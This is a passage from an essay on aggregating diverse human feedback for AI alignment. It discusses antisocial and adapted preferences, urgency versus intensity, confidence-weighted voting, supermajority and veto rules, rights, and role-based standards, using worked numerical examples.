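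Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. He would ignore antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, but count people's concern for others. He reasoned that under utilitarianism we should be benevolent towards people, which doesn't require helping them be cruel. His rule would still count the wish to protect children, but organizers would have to work out people's motives. Two participants can give the same rating to a joke about a religious minority, one because he finds it funny and the other because he wants the minority to feel unwelcome.

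### People who have learned to expect little

Sen and others have pointed out that people who have long been deprived may adjust their desires to what seems possible. Their mild preferences then reflect low expectations and may be a poor measure of how much they would gain.

Suppose 60 of 100 participants speak a language that an AI system handles badly. A change would give them much better answers but make the system slightly slower for the other 40, who would lose 1 unit each. The 60 are used to bad answers, so they value the change at only 0.5 units each and lose by 30 to 40. If they had experienced good answers, they would value it at 2 units each and win by 120 to 40.

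A plain vote would pass the change by 60 to 40. Low expectations usually weaken a preference before they reverse it, so they distort the result of a method that counts intensity more than the result of a plain vote. Equal credits help people who have come to expect little on every issue, because they still have a full budget to spend, but not people who have given up on one issue and spend their credits on others.

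Organizers could let participants use the improved system for a few weeks before rating it. If organizers instead gave more weight to answers that seem too mild, they could replace people's views with their own. Some people really are content with less, and it would be patronizing to treat their contentment as a mistake.

### Strong wants and urgent claims

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, separates how strongly a person wants something from how urgent their claim to it is. He calls a standard for comparing people's gains and losses subjective if it depends only on those people's preferences, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards produce judgments of urgency that conflict strongly with our intuitions. In the paper's best-known example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but this doesn't give him as strong a claim to help with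 the monument as to help with getting enough to eat.

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether they can take ibuprofen. It could answer immediately or first ask what other medicines they take. Of 100 participants, 95 find the extra question annoying and each prefer an immediate answer by 1 unit. The other five take warfarin, a blood thinner, and combining it with ibuprofen increases the risk of serious bleeding. They have taken painkillers before without trouble, so they each prefer the extra question by only 2 units. The total is 95 to 10 against asking, but avoiding a serious bleed seems far more urgent than avoiding a brief annoyance.

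A defender of preferences can reply that the five don't understand the risk. If they did, they might each prefer the question by 30 units, and it would win 150 to 95. This is a good answer when the problem is ignorance, but a severely depressed person may understand that a dose is dangerous and not care. That person's informed preference for a warning is weak, yet their claim to one seems as urgent as anyone else's.

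An objective standard doesn't have to override what people want for their own lives. Urgency can determine how much weight a person's claim has against other people's, while leaving that person free to give it up. For instance, the five could turn off the extra question for themselves, but annoyance among the other 95 wouldn't justify turning it off for the five.

The standard itself is harder to justify. Scanlon concedes that the reasons for using objective criteria seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If bleeding is more urgent than annoyance because people generally want more strongly to avoid it, the standard depends on preferences after all. Saying instead that bleeding matters more morally is circular, because that is what the standard was meant to show. One possible answer is to treat a list of urgent interests as a convention that people with different preferences could all accept.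 Organizers could ask participants which harms would be serious for anyone, and use the answers to decide which claims come first.

### Are participants reporting preferences or judgments?

These arguments assume that participants say what they want, but many rating tasks ask them to judge responses against a criterion instead. Someone can judge that a response is unbiased and still dislike it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who rate responses for training often choose the one that best meets a criterion such as "helpful" or "unbiased", and that developers then call these judgments preferences.

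Mixing answers based on taste with answers based on principle can produce a result that reflects neither. Suppose 40 of 100 participants would enjoy religious jokes but think the AI system should decline to make them. Another 20 wouldn't enjoy them but think it should make them, and the remaining 40 wouldn't enjoy them and think it should decline. In total, 60 participants wouldn't enjoy the jokes and 80 think the system should decline. But if the first 40 answer according to their tastes and the 20 according to their principles, the vote is 60 to 40 in favor of the jokes. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff called this the mixed-motivation problem.

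If participants are judging what is right, a strong answer may mean that they are confident, which is a different reason to give it more weight. Suppose one of two answers is correct, both are equally likely beforehand, and each participant judges independently. A person who is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, multiplies the odds in favor of the answer they choose by p/(1−p). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the best rule gives each person a weight of

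ln(p/(1−p))

and chooses the answer with the larger total. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The first person can therefore outweigh five people like the second, but not six. A person who is right half the time has no weight, and if everyone is equally accurate and does better than chance, the best rule is a majority vote.

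A small difference in accuracy can change the result. If the sixty supporters of the jokes are each right 60% of the time, their weights add up to 24.3. If the forty opponents are each right 65% of the time, their weights add up to 24.8, and they win. How much either side cares makes no difference, but whether people judge independently does. If all forty opponents repeat the opinion of the same religious leader, together they provide no more evidence than one person would.

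The formula requires each person's actual accuracy, and how certain they feel is a poor substitute. Psychologists have often found that people are overconfident on difficult questions. If those who say they are 90% sure are right only 70% of the time, their weight should be 0.85, not 2.20. The formula also magnifies extreme claims, since a stated confidence of 99% gives a weight of 4.60 and complete certainty gives an infinite one. Even people who honestly report their confidence would have far too much influence, and others could gain more by exaggerating theirs.

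Organizers can use test questions to estimate raters' accuracy on factual matters, such as which medicines are dangerous together, but not on the ethics of religious jokes unless they already know the right answers. John Rawls, quoted in *Preferences*, said that the strength of a desire doesn't show that it ought to be satisfied, just as the strength of a conviction doesn't show that it is true.

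### Deciding without adding up

Organizers can protect people who care a great deal without adding up everyone's utilities. They could require a two-thirds majority before the AI system makes the jokes. They could let anyone who would lose at least 3 units veto a response, and hold a majority vote if nobody does. Or they could compare individual losses and reject the option that imposes the largest one. These rules give different results as the size and intensity of the minority change:

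| Rule | 60 for the jokes by 1 unit, 40 against by 3 | 60 for by 1, 40 against by 0.1 | 99 for by 1, 1 against by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Jokes | Jokes | Jokes |
| Largest total | No jokes | Jokes | Jokes |
| Two-thirds majority needed for the jokes | No jokes | No jokes | Jokes |
| Veto for a loss of at least 3 units | No jokes | Jokes | No jokes |
| Avoid the largest individual loss | No jokes | Jokes | No jokes |

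A two-thirds requirement works without information about how strongly people feel, so it protects the forty even when they hardly care. It also favors the default. If the AI system already makes the jokes and stopping them requires a two-thirds vote, the forty lose however strongly they feel. Posner and Weyl criticize supermajorities and court-protected rights more broadly, and say they give minorities either too little power or too much.

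Individual vetoes work badly in large groups. If each participant has an independent 2% chance of seriously objecting to a response, the response has about a 13% chance of avoiding a veto among 100 participants and almost no chance among 1,000. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

Rights are more selective because they protect particular interests, not everything a person strongly objects to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes them as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation. For example, a right to a warning about a dangerous drug combination would hold no matter how many people found the warning annoying. But someone has to decide which interests to protect, and that is still a moral question even if a consultation calls its answers rights. Gabriel adds that it may be difficult to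 guarantee that a system trained to optimize will respect rights. If training only subtracts points for a violation, a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

Comparing individual losses gives weight to one person's serious complaint no matter how many people are on the other side. It requires comparing losses between people, but not adding them up. Its drawback is clearest when the smaller losses are also serious. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) considers a principle that would give one person 20 more years of life instead of giving five more years to each of a thousand others. Under Scanlon's later moral theory, the thousand can't object on the basis of their numbers. Parfit argues that they reasonably could, since together they would lose 5,000 years.

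In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI systems should be aligned with preferences at all. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, an assistant that answers questions about medicines might ask what other drugs a user takes because a good adviser would, even if most users would rather skip the question. A comedy-writing tool and a school tutor could also have different rules about religious jokes, so the sixty and the forty wouldn't have to agree on a single rule for every system.

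Participants would then judge what someone in that role should do, rather than say which response they would like, and the strength of their personal preference would matter less. This might also help people with low expectations, who can know what a good translator or adviser does even if they have never had one.

The approach can no longer settle disagreements by counting. The 100 participants may agree about comedy tools and school tutors but still disagree about whether a good general-purpose assistant makes jokes about religion. If they can't agree, the existing rule stays in place or someone else chooses, which benefits whoever prefers that outcome. Existing roles can also reflect old prejudices, and people whom a profession has long served badly may not want an AI system to copy its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the proposal as part of a research agenda and say they don't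 aim to give a decisive argument for any particular claim.
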